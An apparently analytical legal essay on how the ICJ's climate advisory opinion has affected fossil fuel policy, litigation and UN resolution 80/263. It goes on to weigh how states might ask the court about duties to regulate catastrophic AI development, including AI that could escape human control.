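A group of mostly oil and gas exporters also proposed four amendments. Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, who campaigned for the resolution as members of World's Youth for Climate Justice, report the results.

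| Proposed change | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "as identified by the Court" and have states consider the court's views only "as appropriate" | 34 | 97 |
| Delete the plan to discuss the opinion again in the assembly's 2028–29 session | 33 | 100 |
| Add language on climate finance, and rewrite the paragraph on the energy transition (one joint vote) | 53 | 91 |

The first of the four amendments would have helped producer states most, because it would have turned a call to comply with the law into an invitation to consider the court's views. When Vanuatu moved to put all four to a single vote, Saudi Arabia withdrew the first and Kuwait withdrew the second. They then reintroduced both amendments and lost a separate vote on each.

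The finance amendment had broader appeal. Algeria introduced it for 13 states, and China added its name. Algeria argued that the text dwelt on cutting emissions and left out what rich countries owe poorer ones. Small island states would gain from more climate finance, but they opposed the amendment because they did not want to reopen the compromise. Palau, speaking for them, said they would not renegotiate the Paris Agreement in the General Assembly.

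### What Vanuatu gave up

Vanuatu's first draft, from February 2026, was much tougher on producers than the final text. It called for states to phase out both the production and the use of fossil fuels in a "rapid, just and quantified" way, according to the climate news outlet Drilled. The final text instead refers to a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems, the wording that governments agreed in Dubai in 2023. Vanuatu's climate justice envoy, Lee-Ann Sackett, called the change a "major concession".

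The new wording matters to an exporter because it refers to energy systems and does not mention production. A government can clean up its energy system with wind farms and electric cars while its companies keep selling oil abroad.

The resolution is also weaker than the opinion on subsidies. The assembly asked only for an end to "inefficient" ones that neither address energy poverty nor support a just transition, restoring a qualifier that the judges had left out. ICLRC's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263*, an analysis from a Russian legal research centre, notes that the court never referred to the resolution's energy measures, which come from the Dubai conference.

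Vanuatu also dropped a proposed international register of damage to collect evidence of losses from climate change. The United States, China, the European Union, Japan and several oil producers had objected that the register went beyond the opinion, according to an AFP report carried by the Pacific news service PINA. A possible new mechanism for settling reparation claims, raised in earlier drafts, was also dropped. ICLRC thinks these cuts were needed to win over developed countries, particularly in Europe.

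The UN secretary-general has still been asked to report, in the session that opens in September 2027, on "ways to advance compliance" with the obligations the court identified. The report may not attribute responsibility to any state, so it will not name a producer that ignores the opinion as a lawbreaker. Climate Rights International (2026), a campaign group, complained that opponents had limited the secretary-general's independence and capacity to assess whether states were complying.

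### Does the vote strengthen the law?

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but how governments vote and explain their votes is evidence of what they accept as law. The judges had not surveyed what states do, and the endorsement by 141 governments of a text that treats the duty as existing law helps fill that gap in the opinion. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Vanuatu's legal counsel, argues that states "can no longer credibly claim" that their climate obligations are confined to the treaties (quoted in Shetye et al.).

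That conclusion is fair for the general duty, but the same record gives little support to a rule against new oil fields. Suriname co-sponsored the resolution, then told the assembly it would keep developing its oil and gas, according to UN Transcripts. The country cited its right to develop and its forests, which absorb more carbon than it emits.

Norway voted in favour but said that the resolution went further than the opinion on some points. It wanted the secretary-general's report to avoid creating new mechanisms or determining any state's responsibility. Indonesia, a major coal exporter, also voted in favour but insisted that the text implied no automatic liability or compensation. These governments accepted that they have climate obligations but gave no sign of believing that they must therefore stop producing fossil fuels.

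The majority in New York also helped little at the next annual climate conference, COP31, hosted by Türkiye in November 2026. These conferences work by consensus, so a small group can block what 141 states support. The conference ended without an overarching agreement after the EU and others rejected a draft that left out fossil fuels, according to Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026).

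### The courts and Norway's Arctic oil

National judges have started to use the opinion. Internazionale reports that a Dutch court cited it in finding that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. That case concerned the government's climate policy and did not involve an extraction licence.

The most important European judgment on extraction since the opinion is *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, which the European Court of Human Rights delivered on 28 October 2025. The case arose from ten petroleum licences that Norway awarded in the Arctic in 2016. Environmental groups and young activists argued that Norway had violated their rights by allowing exploration without properly assessing how the oil would affect the climate.

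The court held unanimously that Norway had not violated the right to respect for private and family life, which the court reads as including protection from serious climate harm. It saw nothing inherently wrong with Norway's system of leaving the full climate assessment until a company has found oil and applies to produce it.

But the judges also set requirements for an assessment. The state must carry it out in good faith, in time and on the best available science, according to the court's summary, *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025). The assessment must include downstream emissions, even from fuel burned abroad, as Millet News' *European Court of Human Rights sets key climate precedent* (2025) reports. The Norwegian Human Rights Institution's *ECtHR finds no violation in climate case against Norway* stresses that the assessment must be done before production begins.

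If the state with the 500-million-barrel field were Norway, it would have to publish an estimate of the field's 215 million tonnes of downstream emissions before producing any oil, but it could grant the exploration licence first. The judgment may therefore be less strict on exploration than the climate opinion, in which the International Court of Justice listed granting exploration licences among the ways a state can fail to protect the climate.

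By the time a ministry sees the full estimate, the company has spent money and found oil, so refusing the project will be more expensive and more controversial than it would have been at the start. The Strasbourg judges tried to limit this problem by requiring that people affected by the climate risks have an effective way to challenge a project's authorisation.

European courts were already moving toward the rule on downstream emissions before the climate opinion. In June 2024 the UK Supreme Court held that a local authority should have considered the emissions from burning oil before it approved wells in Surrey. In May 2025, two months before the climate opinion, the EFTA Court, which interprets European economic law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, reached a similar view about Norwegian oil fields. The opinion added the support of the UN's principal court, but European judges could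 very probably have arrived at the same rule without it.

The opinion had no part in the appeal ruling in *Milieudefensie v Shell*, a Dutch case that sought to make the oil company cut its emissions. The appeal court ruled in November 2024, eight months before the opinion, and refused to impose a specific target on Shell. *What Does the New UN Climate Resolution Mean for Fossil Fuel Expansion* (2026), by Vesga Correa, a lawyer at the campaign group Oil Change International, nevertheless cites the case as an example of litigation that the opinion has strengthened. The opinion may still help the claimants in later stages.

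### Four licensing decisions

If the opinion were restraining producing states, the effect should eventually appear in the licences they grant and refuse. Four decisions from its first months suggest that domestic politics and national law still mattered far more than the opinion did.

On 31 July 2025, eight days after the court issued its opinion, New Zealand's parliament repealed a 2018 ban on new offshore oil and gas exploration. The governing parties had promised the repeal before the 2023 election, and the bill was nearly through parliament when the opinion came out. The government argued that the country was running short of gas. The repeal is close to the kind of change in policy on exploiting resources that the judges thought might require a state to notify and consult other states.

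In September 2025 Australia's environment minister, Murray Watt, approved an extension of the North West Shelf gas project to 2070. The main dispute in the approval process was whether air pollution from the plant would damage ancient rock art nearby. Australian environmental law did not require the minister to weigh the climate effects of burning the gas overseas, an omission that the opinion makes hard to defend.

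On 20 October 2025, three weeks before Brazil opened that year's climate conference in Belém, its environmental agency, Ibama, allowed the state-controlled oil company Petrobras to drill an exploratory well off the mouth of the Amazon. The approval came after changes to Petrobras's plans for responding to an oil spill and rescuing wildlife, which the agency and the company had argued over for years.

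The United Kingdom, by contrast, confirmed in November 2025 that it would issue no new licences to explore for oil and gas, although it would let companies drill some wells connected to existing fields. The Labour Party had already promised not to issue new licences in its 2024 manifesto, a year before the court gave its opinion, so the decision is no better evidence of the court's influence than the three approvals.

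All four countries voted for resolution 80/263 the following May. In WWF New Zealand's *Major UN climate resolution ramps up pressure on New Zealand*, Laura MacKay of Lawyers for Climate Action says the gap between the government's international rhetoric and its domestic action is becoming hard to defend. A government can reply that it has assessed its policies and believes they satisfy due diligence. It now needs such a reply because of the opinion, and having voted for the resolution, it would find it awkward to dismiss the question.

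### The case for a fossil fuel treaty

The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative wants states to negotiate a treaty that would end new oil, gas and coal development, wind down existing production in line with the 1.5°C goal, and support workers and countries that depend on the industry. Seventeen states were taking part in the treaty discussions when the court delivered its opinion. Vanuatu, one of the 17, has treated the court case and the treaty as parts of one strategy. Its climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, said the country was "pulling all international levers possible".

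The day after the opinion, the initiative published *International Court of Justice declares states have obligation to address fossil fuels* (2025). The initiative bases its argument for a treaty on the duty to cooperate, which the judges had called the foundation of meaningful international efforts on climate change. They had also called treaties "a principal expression" of that cooperation. No existing treaty sets how much producer states may extract, so the initiative concludes that they should negotiate one.

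Using the opinion to support a treaty on production is better than treating it as a ban. A treaty could set how much each country may still produce, which judges are badly placed to do. It would also address the defence that another country would supply the oil, because each producer could agree to limit production only if the others did too.

But the argument shows only that a treaty would be a good way to cooperate, since the court left states free to choose other ways. The main producers also haven't shown any interest. Colombia, which exports coal and oil, takes part in the initiative, but none of the three largest oil producers does.

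The initiative also omits the failure to act from the court's sentence on production, licensing and subsidies, as many summaries do. A statement published by WWF New Zealand goes further and wrongly attributes to the court a warning that new fossil fuel expansion is likely to be incompatible with international law.

Vesga Correa makes much the same argument as Hailes, but more cautiously, saying that continued support for expansion "may be inconsistent" with the law. The argument depends on research finding that the 1.5°C goal requires an end to fossil fuel expansion. A producer state could accept the whole opinion and still dispute that finding, for example by arguing that its new field would replace older and dirtier production elsewhere.

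Other groups have applied the argument to countries that finance extraction. Solutions for Our Climate (2026), a South Korean organisation, applies it to South Korea and Japan, which it ranks second and third among public financiers of fossil fuel projects abroad. The Bretton Woods Project's *International Court of Justice ruling delivers ‘earthquake’ on states’ obligations* reports the view that the opinion could also affect how governments vote on fossil fuel investments at the World Bank. The judges named subsidies, and a cheap government loan to a foreign gas terminal closely resembles one. It is harder to say whether a lender has enough control over a project in another country to owe a duty of prevention, and the judges did not decide this.

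### What happens when a government stops a project?

A government that acts on the opinion may have to compensate foreign investors. Under many investment treaties, a foreign company can take a state to arbitration if it believes the state has expropriated its investment or treated it unfairly. In 2022, for instance, a tribunal ordered Italy to pay the British company Rockhopper about €190 million after Italy banned drilling near its coast. A review committee annulled the award in 2025, for reasons unrelated to climate change. According to the Bretton Woods Project, investors brought a record number of claims over fossil fuel and mining projects in 2025.

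Several commentators think the opinion will help governments defend themselves against investors' claims. *Owed to All, Claimed by One* (Sikarwar, 2026) collects their views. The International Institute for Sustainable Development argues in a policy brief that tribunals can no longer read investment treaties in isolation, and that states can now challenge the usual standards on fair treatment, expropriation and compensation. Cotula and Coleman, of the International Institute for Environment and Development, argue that climate obligations require states to bring their investment treaties into line with climate goals. The law firm Taylor Wessing sees a possible shift in the balance between protecting investors and leaving governments free to regulate. All of them can draw on Judge Cleveland's comments on investment treaties in her separate declaration.

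Suppose a foreign company has spent $400 million exploring the example field and expects $3 billion in profit when the ministry revokes its licence. The company says it was entitled to expect the licence to last. The ministry replies that no careful investor could expect this after July 2025, when the court said that granting exploration licences could breach a state's duty. If the tribunal agrees, the company may lose. Even if the company wins, the tribunal might award only the money it spent, reasoning that the profits depended on production the state was never free to promise. The state would then pay $2.6 billion less than if the tribunal had awarded the full expected profit.

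Sikarwar thinks the optimistic reading is wrong, or at least "far too quick". The court explained what states owe one another, whereas a tribunal decides what a state owes a private company under an investment treaty. Sikarwar accepts that customary law binds states and that tribunals can apply it, but argues that tribunals don't have to apply the opinion, that the obligations it describes do not match the question a tribunal must decide, and that it comes too late.

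The mismatch is the most serious problem for the ministry. It may have a duty to other states to revoke the licence and still owe the company compensation, just as a government can take a farm to build a flood barrier but must pay the farmer. In that case, the opinion would justify the cancellation without reducing the compensation. Cleveland's declaration would help the ministry more, but it is the view of one judge.

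Timing is a problem when a company invested long before 2025. The ministry could argue that the judges only described existing law. The company would reply that lawyers disagreed before the opinion about whether the duty applied to greenhouse gases, and that it could hardly have been expected to know the answer before states did.

The sceptical view therefore seems right about older projects, unless tribunals change their approach or governments amend the treaties. Sikarwar cites Gu, who expects the opinion to work slowly, first by making certain practices seem legitimate and later by changing custom. Sikarwar agrees with this as a long-run prediction.

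A government has less reason to fear claims when it refuses a new licence. A company that has never held a licence usually has no investment to protect, so a ministry that refuses to license the example field would probably owe nothing. Each licence it grants creates another possible claimant if the government later changes its mind, and a finance ministry might find this a more persuasive reason to refuse than the court's reasoning about the climate.

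### Does the opinion make negotiations harder?

Another criticism is that the court may have damaged the diplomacy that any agreement about fossil fuels depends on. In September 2025, Daniel Bodansky, an American law professor, and Susan Biniaz, formerly the US State Department's lead climate lawyer, feared "unintended chilling effects on the conduct of global climate diplomacy", as Lang and Koecke report in *Rising to the Occasion*.

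Negotiators who cannot agree often choose words that each side can read in its own way, or put a promise in a non-binding decision. For example, an island state could present the 2023 call to transition away from fossil fuels as the beginning of the end for oil, while an exporter could accept it because it set no date and did not mention production. But the judges relied on conference decisions to settle the Paris Agreement's primary goal, so a cautious government might now refuse a vague phrase for fear that it will become a legal obligation, a risk that Voigt also saw.

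Some governments have this fear. Türkiye, soon to host COP31, abstained on resolution 80/263 and warned that the way others interpreted the text might affect the climate negotiations. The failure in Antalya six months later does not necessarily confirm the fear. Governments had also failed to agree on repeating the Dubai call at their 2024 conference, before the court issued its opinion, and exporters had reasons to resist such language long before then.

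Lang and Koecke reply that climate change, as the most urgent challenge of our time, can hardly be the one issue on which courts should not clarify the law. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the court should have stayed silent, but it does not quite address the objection, which is about the opinion's effect on future talks.

A better reply is that negotiators can still protect a compromise by stating that a decision is not an agreement about how to interpret the treaty. A court would find such a clear statement difficult to ignore. Negotiators do not seem to have given up on ambiguity either, since 141 states voted for the Dubai wording ten months after the opinion. The vagueness also had a drawback, because it allowed exporters to endorse the transition while issuing licences for more oil. If the opinion makes that a little harder, some loss of diplomatic convenience may be justified.

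Bodansky and Biniaz could still be right, because it is hard to observe a promise that a government would have made if its lawyers had been less cautious.

### How much of this is the court's doing?

Resolution 80/263, including its plan for a report on compliance in the 2027–28 session, would not exist without the opinion. Lawyers have also been quick to use the opinion. Papadaki finds that it has featured in every topic on the International Law Commission's current programme, including those that have little to do with the climate. Other factors better explain the licensing decisions in New Zealand, Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom, and the European rule on downstream emissions.

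Sixteen months is a short time to judge the opinion's effect, because an oil project can take ten years to go from licence to production and a lawsuit can take almost as long. The evidence would be more convincing if a ministry refused to approve a field because it could not reconcile the project with its duty to other states, if a judge relied on paragraph 427 to cancel a licence, or if a tribunal reduced a company's compensation because of the opinion.

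The opinion's opponents appear to expect it to affect fossil fuel producers. The United States pressed Vanuatu to withdraw a resolution about the opinion, although neither the resolution nor the opinion is binding, and Saudi Arabia tried to remove the words "as identified by the Court" from the resolution.

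## Who could ask the court about catastrophic AI development?

No government or UN body appears to have proposed asking the International Court of Justice about catastrophic AI development, meaning building AI systems that could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The closest proposal, from a legal scholar, concerns weapons.

Jaymanne (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the court should rule on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon might not recognise that a civilian who had joined the fighting has stopped. Investigators might also be unable to find out why it fired, which would make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Jaymanne would accept either a contentious case or an advisory opinion, but names no state to sue and no body to make the request, and the court cannot act until somebody asks it to. The part of the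 proposal that asks the judges to consider whether a prohibition "should be contemplated" would also need rewriting, because that is a question for the states that make the law.

An opinion on autonomous weapons would cover only part of the subject of catastrophic AI development, because a civilian AI system with no weapons could also escape human control. It would also cover some weapons that may not pose a catastrophic risk, such as a drone that picks its own targets but threatens nobody beyond the battlefield.

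Scholars who write about catastrophic AI have mostly looked to institutions other than the International Court of Justice. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They recommend testing that duty before human rights bodies, partly because it might be hard to find another international tribunal with jurisdiction. Jurisdiction is a serious obstacle to a lawsuit, but an advisory request avoids it because no state has to consent to being sued. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) instead discusses a treaty, with the International Criminal Court as a model for enforcing it.

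Diplomats have also focused on treaties. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). In November governments meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

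A campaign for an opinion could still start quickly, since only one government needs to raise the idea. Slovenia, for example, used a speech to the General Assembly to call for an opinion on the legal limits of the Security Council veto, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Might or Right* recounts. Getting from a speech to a request takes longer, and took 12 years in the case of the climate opinion.

### The General Assembly and the Security Council

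The General Assembly is the most promising route. It may ask the court any legal question, and each state has one vote and no veto. In the Geneva weapons talks, by contrast, decisions require consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) accuses a few military powers, notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, of exploiting that rule to prevent progress.

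An advisory request also suits a danger that has not yet injured any particular state. Hofbauer (2023) observes in *Not Just a Participation Trophy* that international procedure is still built around parties with individual interests, and asks whether advisory opinions might protect public interests better.

Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, the assembly decides "important questions" by two-thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions by a simple majority. Abstentions do not count. The assembly's 1994 request for an opinion on nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43. That was 64 per cent, just under two-thirds, so a simple majority was enough.

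Opponents of an AI request could try to raise the threshold for passing it, because the assembly can decide by simple majority that a further category of question requires a two-thirds majority. If 87 states voted for the request, opponents would need 87 votes to block it under the ordinary rule but only 44 under the two-thirds rule.

A close vote would not weaken the request before the court. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court said it would not consider how the votes on that request had been distributed.

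The Security Council may also ask any legal question, but it has done so only once, in 1970, about South Africa's presence in Namibia. A request needs nine of the council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Three of them, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, are host states, meaning that companies or public bodies under their jurisdiction develop the most capable AI systems.

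### Why the court turned away the World Health Organization

Specialised agencies have a narrower right to ask, as the World Health Organization (WHO) case showed. In May 1993 the WHO asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. On 8 July 1996 the court decided by 11 votes to 3 that it could not answer.

The judges accepted that the WHO had permission to request opinions and that its question was a legal one, but they held that the question fell outside the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO's constitution allows it to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, for example by helping countries prepare to treat the injured. Those effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is lawful, so the WHO did not need an answer to do its work.

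The court added that each agency's powers are limited to its own sector, while the use of force and the regulation of armaments are matters for the United Nations. The General Assembly had welcomed the WHO's request, but the judges did not think this political support had enlarged the agency's powers. On the same day, they answered the assembly's own question about nuclear weapons. The refusal depended on who was asking, not on the discretion to decline that the court had in the climate proceedings.

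The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, two agencies with an interest in AI, would face the same difficulty. The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards. It could probably ask the court how to interpret its own treaties, but it can set standards without knowing whether a government must stop a company from building an uncontrollable system.

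UNESCO has a better claim, since its responsibilities include science and its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The court's 1996 reasoning about disarmament would also matter less, because civilian AI is further from that subject than nuclear weapons are. But UNESCO can promote ethical AI whether or not reckless development breaks international law, and the court rejected the WHO's request on much the same grounds.

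An agency's safest question is one about its own rules. In 2023, for example, the International Labour Organization asked the court whether one of its own conventions protects the right to strike. UNESCO could just as safely ask what duties its members have regarding AI under its constitution, but the court would probably say little about catastrophe in its answer.

### Regional courts

A regional human rights court could give an opinion sooner, but it could interpret only part of the law. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which small island states asked for a climate opinion through a commission they had set up, is less suitable because an AI request has no obvious link to the sea.

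The Inter-American Court of Human Rights is the best regional option, because any member of the Organization of American States may ask it for an opinion. In November 2022 Mexico asked about private arms companies and their effects on human rights, according to *Función Consultiva* in the court's annual report. That request is a useful precedent for asking what governments must do about companies whose products could cause deaths abroad. The United States belongs to the organisation, but it has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights and would reject any claim that the court could bind it. China and the United Kingdom are outside the court's jurisdiction.

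A state that chose this route would also have limited control over the question the court answered. The Inter-American judges reformulated the climate questions that Chile and Colombia sent them, according to a transcript of the court's summary in Acción Ecológica's *Opinión consultiva 32 sobre emergencia climática y derechos humanos*.

In Africa, the request need not come from a government. The Pan African Lawyers Union asked the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights about climate change in 2025. A separate vote attached to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' climate opinion, *Votos Opinion Consultiva OC 32* (2025), lists that request as pending. An African Court opinion on AI could describe African governments' duties to protect their people, but none of the leading host states for AI development is African.

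The European Court of Human Rights has jurisdiction over the United Kingdom and France, which both have AI companies, but its advisory procedures are poorly suited to questions about catastrophic AI development. The committee of governments that may request an opinion cannot ask about the content of human rights. The highest courts of participating countries may also request one, only about cases before them. Individuals who believe a government has failed to protect their lives would have to bring an ordinary complaint, which is the kind of litigation Druzin and colleagues have in mind.

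An answer from one of these courts could still help a later request to the International Court of Justice. Le Moli (2026) finds in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* that the three international climate opinions share a legal core, including a stringent duty of due diligence. If a regional court had already applied such a duty to AI developers, the assembly's members would have less reason to fear that the question was too new for judges.

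### What earlier votes suggest

The climate request is a misleading guide to the support that a request usually gets.

| Subject of request | For | Against | Abstained | Permanent Security Council members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1994 | 78 | 43 | 38 | France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Chagos Archipelago, 2017 | 94 | 15 | 65 | United Kingdom, United States |
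| Israel's conduct in occupied Palestinian territory, 2022 | 87 | 26 | 53 | United Kingdom, United States |
| Climate change, 2023 | No vote, 132 sponsors | No vote | No vote | No vote |

None of the three General Assembly requests that went to a vote had the support of even half the UN's members. They passed because so many governments abstained or stayed away. Verfassungsblog (2023) described the assembly's requests as questions that most of the world has decided need answers, which was true of the climate request but not of these three.

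The United States and the United Kingdom voted against all three and lost each time. Host states therefore could not stop an AI request with their own votes alone and would need to persuade dozens of other states.

The assembly's resolutions on AI have had much wider support.

| Resolution | Subject | Led by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265, March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI outside the military | United States | No vote; more than 120 other states backed it |
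| 78/311, July 2024 | Helping poorer countries to develop and use AI | China | No vote |
| 79/62, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Austria | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions |
| 79/239, December 2024 | AI in the military | Netherlands and South Korea | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstentions |
| 79/325, August 2025 | A scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI | Costa Rica and Spain | No vote |

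Little of this support would automatically carry over to a request for an opinion, because the resolutions committed governments to so little. Mishra (2024) reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that the assembly used resolution 78/265 to call for respect for human rights in the design, development and use of AI. The resolution created no binding rules or means of enforcement.

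Resolution 79/239 is more useful to a lawyer. In it, the assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The 159 governments that voted for it would find it awkward to argue that AI is outside international law. They could still argue that the law requires nothing specific of them, and that the resolution does not cover the civilian companies that build most of the leading systems.

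The votes on autonomous weapons show how support can change. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution (Perrin 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). In a committee vote on the next year's text in November 2025, 156 states supported it and five opposed it, this time including the United States.

### Where the host states stand

The United States would almost certainly oppose a request. It led the assembly's first AI resolution under President Biden, but the Trump administration has taken a different view. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes a series of Security Council and General Assembly meetings in September 2025 at which officials and executives discussed closer international scrutiny of AI. At the council's meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the United States rejected "all efforts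 by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI. In the weapons talks the United States has since proposed a five-year path towards a non-binding agreement. It also voted in May 2026 against welcoming the climate opinion.

China is harder to predict. In July 2025 it became the first major power to formally propose a world organisation for cooperation on AI, according to Völkerrechtsblog, and it generally favours giving the UN a large role. But an organisation that China helps to design is very different from a court that might find fault with how China supervises its companies. China neither sponsored nor opposed the climate request, then voted to welcome the court's opinion. It could well be similarly cautious about AI, especially if the United States led the opposition and China could benefit from not joining it.

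The United Kingdom has come closest to raising the subject that a request to the court might cover. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

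A sponsor could argue that the compact and the opinion would complement each other, since the court would set out states' existing obligations and the compact could add practical detail. The British government might prefer to keep them apart, because it needs American and Chinese cooperation for its compact and a request would annoy at least one of them. It has also voted against past requests, which suggests caution, although two of those votes concerned its own territory or nuclear weapons. It seems more likely to abstain, or to ask other states to wait until after the G20 summit, than to sponsor a request.

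### Who might sponsor a request?

Smaller states would have to lead, as Vanuatu did. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists 21 sponsors of the 2025 draft, and these states are reasonable candidates. They include Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Switzerland and several small island states. Four of them, the Philippines, San Marino, Sierra Leone and Tonga, are also listed as sponsors in the United Nations draft of the 2026 climate resolution. According to PINA, the Philippines and Sierra Leone were in the core group that worked on the first version of that resolution, so their diplomats have recent experience of both subjects.

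Costa Rica may be the strongest candidate. It helped to draft the climate request, sponsored the weapons text and, with Spain, led the negotiations on the UN's AI panel. Liechtenstein also helped to draft the climate request and sponsored the weapons text. None of these governments has said that it would support a request on catastrophic AI, and concern about armed drones does not guarantee that it would.

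It is harder to predict the votes of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, which hold a majority in the assembly. Many worry more about being left without AI than about it escaping control, which is one reason China's resolution on helping poorer countries passed so easily. They could see a request about catastrophic AI development as an attempt to restrict the technology before they have benefited much from it.

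Supporters would also have to withstand pressure. Vanuatu's legal counsel told Drilled that during the negotiations on the climate resolution, a group of countries that reportedly included the United States lobbied governments that had supported earlier steps. On AI, the United States would have more leverage because many governments want American chips and data centres.

As a rough guess from these votes, a carefully worded request could attract 80 to 110 votes, with most other states abstaining. That would probably be enough to adopt it, but it would not match the consensus on the climate request unless a serious AI accident or a change in US policy altered the politics first.

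### Two sample questions

The wording would affect both the vote and the usefulness of the answer. No government has proposed either of the questions below, which are illustrations only. The broad one follows the climate request:

> A broad question could read as follows: (a) What are the obligations of States under international law to protect other States, and present and future generations, from catastrophic harm arising from the development of artificial intelligence? (b) What are the legal consequences for States that breach those obligations?

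The narrow one concerns companies:

> The following is an example of a narrow question. Does international law require a State to regulate companies under its jurisdiction that develop artificial intelligence systems that could escape human control? If so, must the State ensure an independent assessment of that risk before a company trains or releases such a system?

Part (b) of the broad question is about a breach, whereas in the climate request the assembly asked about states that had already caused significant harm. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so the climate wording would not cover any state. Asking about a breach avoids this problem because a state can fail in its duty to prevent harm before any harm occurs.

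The broad question would probably attract more sponsors. It contains no accusation, and each government could hope to have its own concerns included. Sponsors could add a reference to cooperation and sharing the benefits of AI to reassure poorer countries, though every addition would give the judges another subject to cover in general terms. The narrow question would not burden most states, because they have no such companies to regulate. But it would plainly be aimed at the few states that host them, even without naming those states, and they would lobby harder against it.

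The court is more likely to give a clear answer to the narrow question. It could answer the broad one in full by surveying existing duties, without saying whether a government must inspect any AI company. Mayer made a similar complaint about the climate opinions.

But narrow wording is also risky. In 2008 the assembly asked only whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was in accordance with international law. The court replied that the declaration had broken no rule, and did not decide whether Kosovo had become a state. If the judges answered the second half of the narrow AI question by saying that no rule specifically requires an assessment before training, host governments would quote that sentence for years. The broad question is less likely to produce such a damaging reply, because the judges could still rely on due diligence.

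The court would probably not refuse either question, because both ask what the law requires and it has never declined a request from the General Assembly. Sponsors could increase the risk of refusal by adding accusations. JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, published the objection that the assembly's 2022 questions about Israel assumed the violations the court was supposed to examine. The judges answered those questions anyway, but the dispute gave governments that disliked the request a respectable reason to vote against it. An AI request that referred to host states' "continuing failure" to control developers would be open to the same objection.

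The words "could escape human control" might cause a different problem. Opponents would say that the judges cannot settle a technical dispute about which systems are dangerous, and that a lack of facts was one reason for the refusal in the Eastern Carelia case. Sponsors could meet this objection by asking what a state must do once it has credible scientific evidence of the risk. The judges would then not have to decide whether any existing system poses that risk.

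The best request would probably combine the two illustrations, with the broad question first and the duty to regulate companies as a specific part of it. A single resolution can cover both. IUCN's *Vanuatu's proposed request for an advisory opinion* (2022) counted at least three questions in Vanuatu's draft, although the draft presented them as one. Sponsors could also drop the part about companies to win votes, as Vanuatu later dropped its demand for a fossil fuel phase-out, but the resulting opinion might then be too general to guide a host state.

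## What duties could the court find that states have over AI developers?

No treaty specifies what a government must do about a company whose AI system might kill millions of people or escape human control. The court would have to rely on older, more general law, as it has before. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* calls international law "technology neutral" and points out that the court has applied the rules on armed force to weapons of every kind. Few lawyers doubt that international law covers AI in this general sense, but lawyers disagree about whether it requires a government to take any specific action before harm occurs.

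### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a duty to guard against harm from AI, at least from AI that might cause human extinction. They start from the precautionary approach, which states wrote into environmental treaties and later into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They infer from these agreements that precaution is a general principle of international law, so governments cannot wait for proof before acting on a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They think the alarm among AI experts is enough to show such a threat. Part of their evidence is a 2022 survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war.

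Human rights law then requires states to act, because under the right to life they must protect people from grave but uncertain dangers. The European Court of Human Rights has said this duty requires rules on the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of a dangerous activity.

Small island states once reasoned the same way about the climate. In 1991, when the science was less settled, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert van Lierop told negotiators that his group could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

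The weakest step in the argument is from "uncertainty is no excuse" to "you must act", because removing an excuse does not create an obligation. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a more modest reading, on which precaution only justifies regulation, for example by helping a government that restricts AI products to defend itself against a trade complaint. Their footnotes also include evidence against the argument. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle, and one scholar thinks the principle applies only to the environment.

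The climate opinion helps here because the judges treated precaution as part of due diligence. Precaution can therefore rule out an excuse under an existing duty, without having to be the sole basis for that duty. The article also proposes that developers should have to prove their products safe, but the court has been less receptive to that idea. In *Pulp Mills*, it said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

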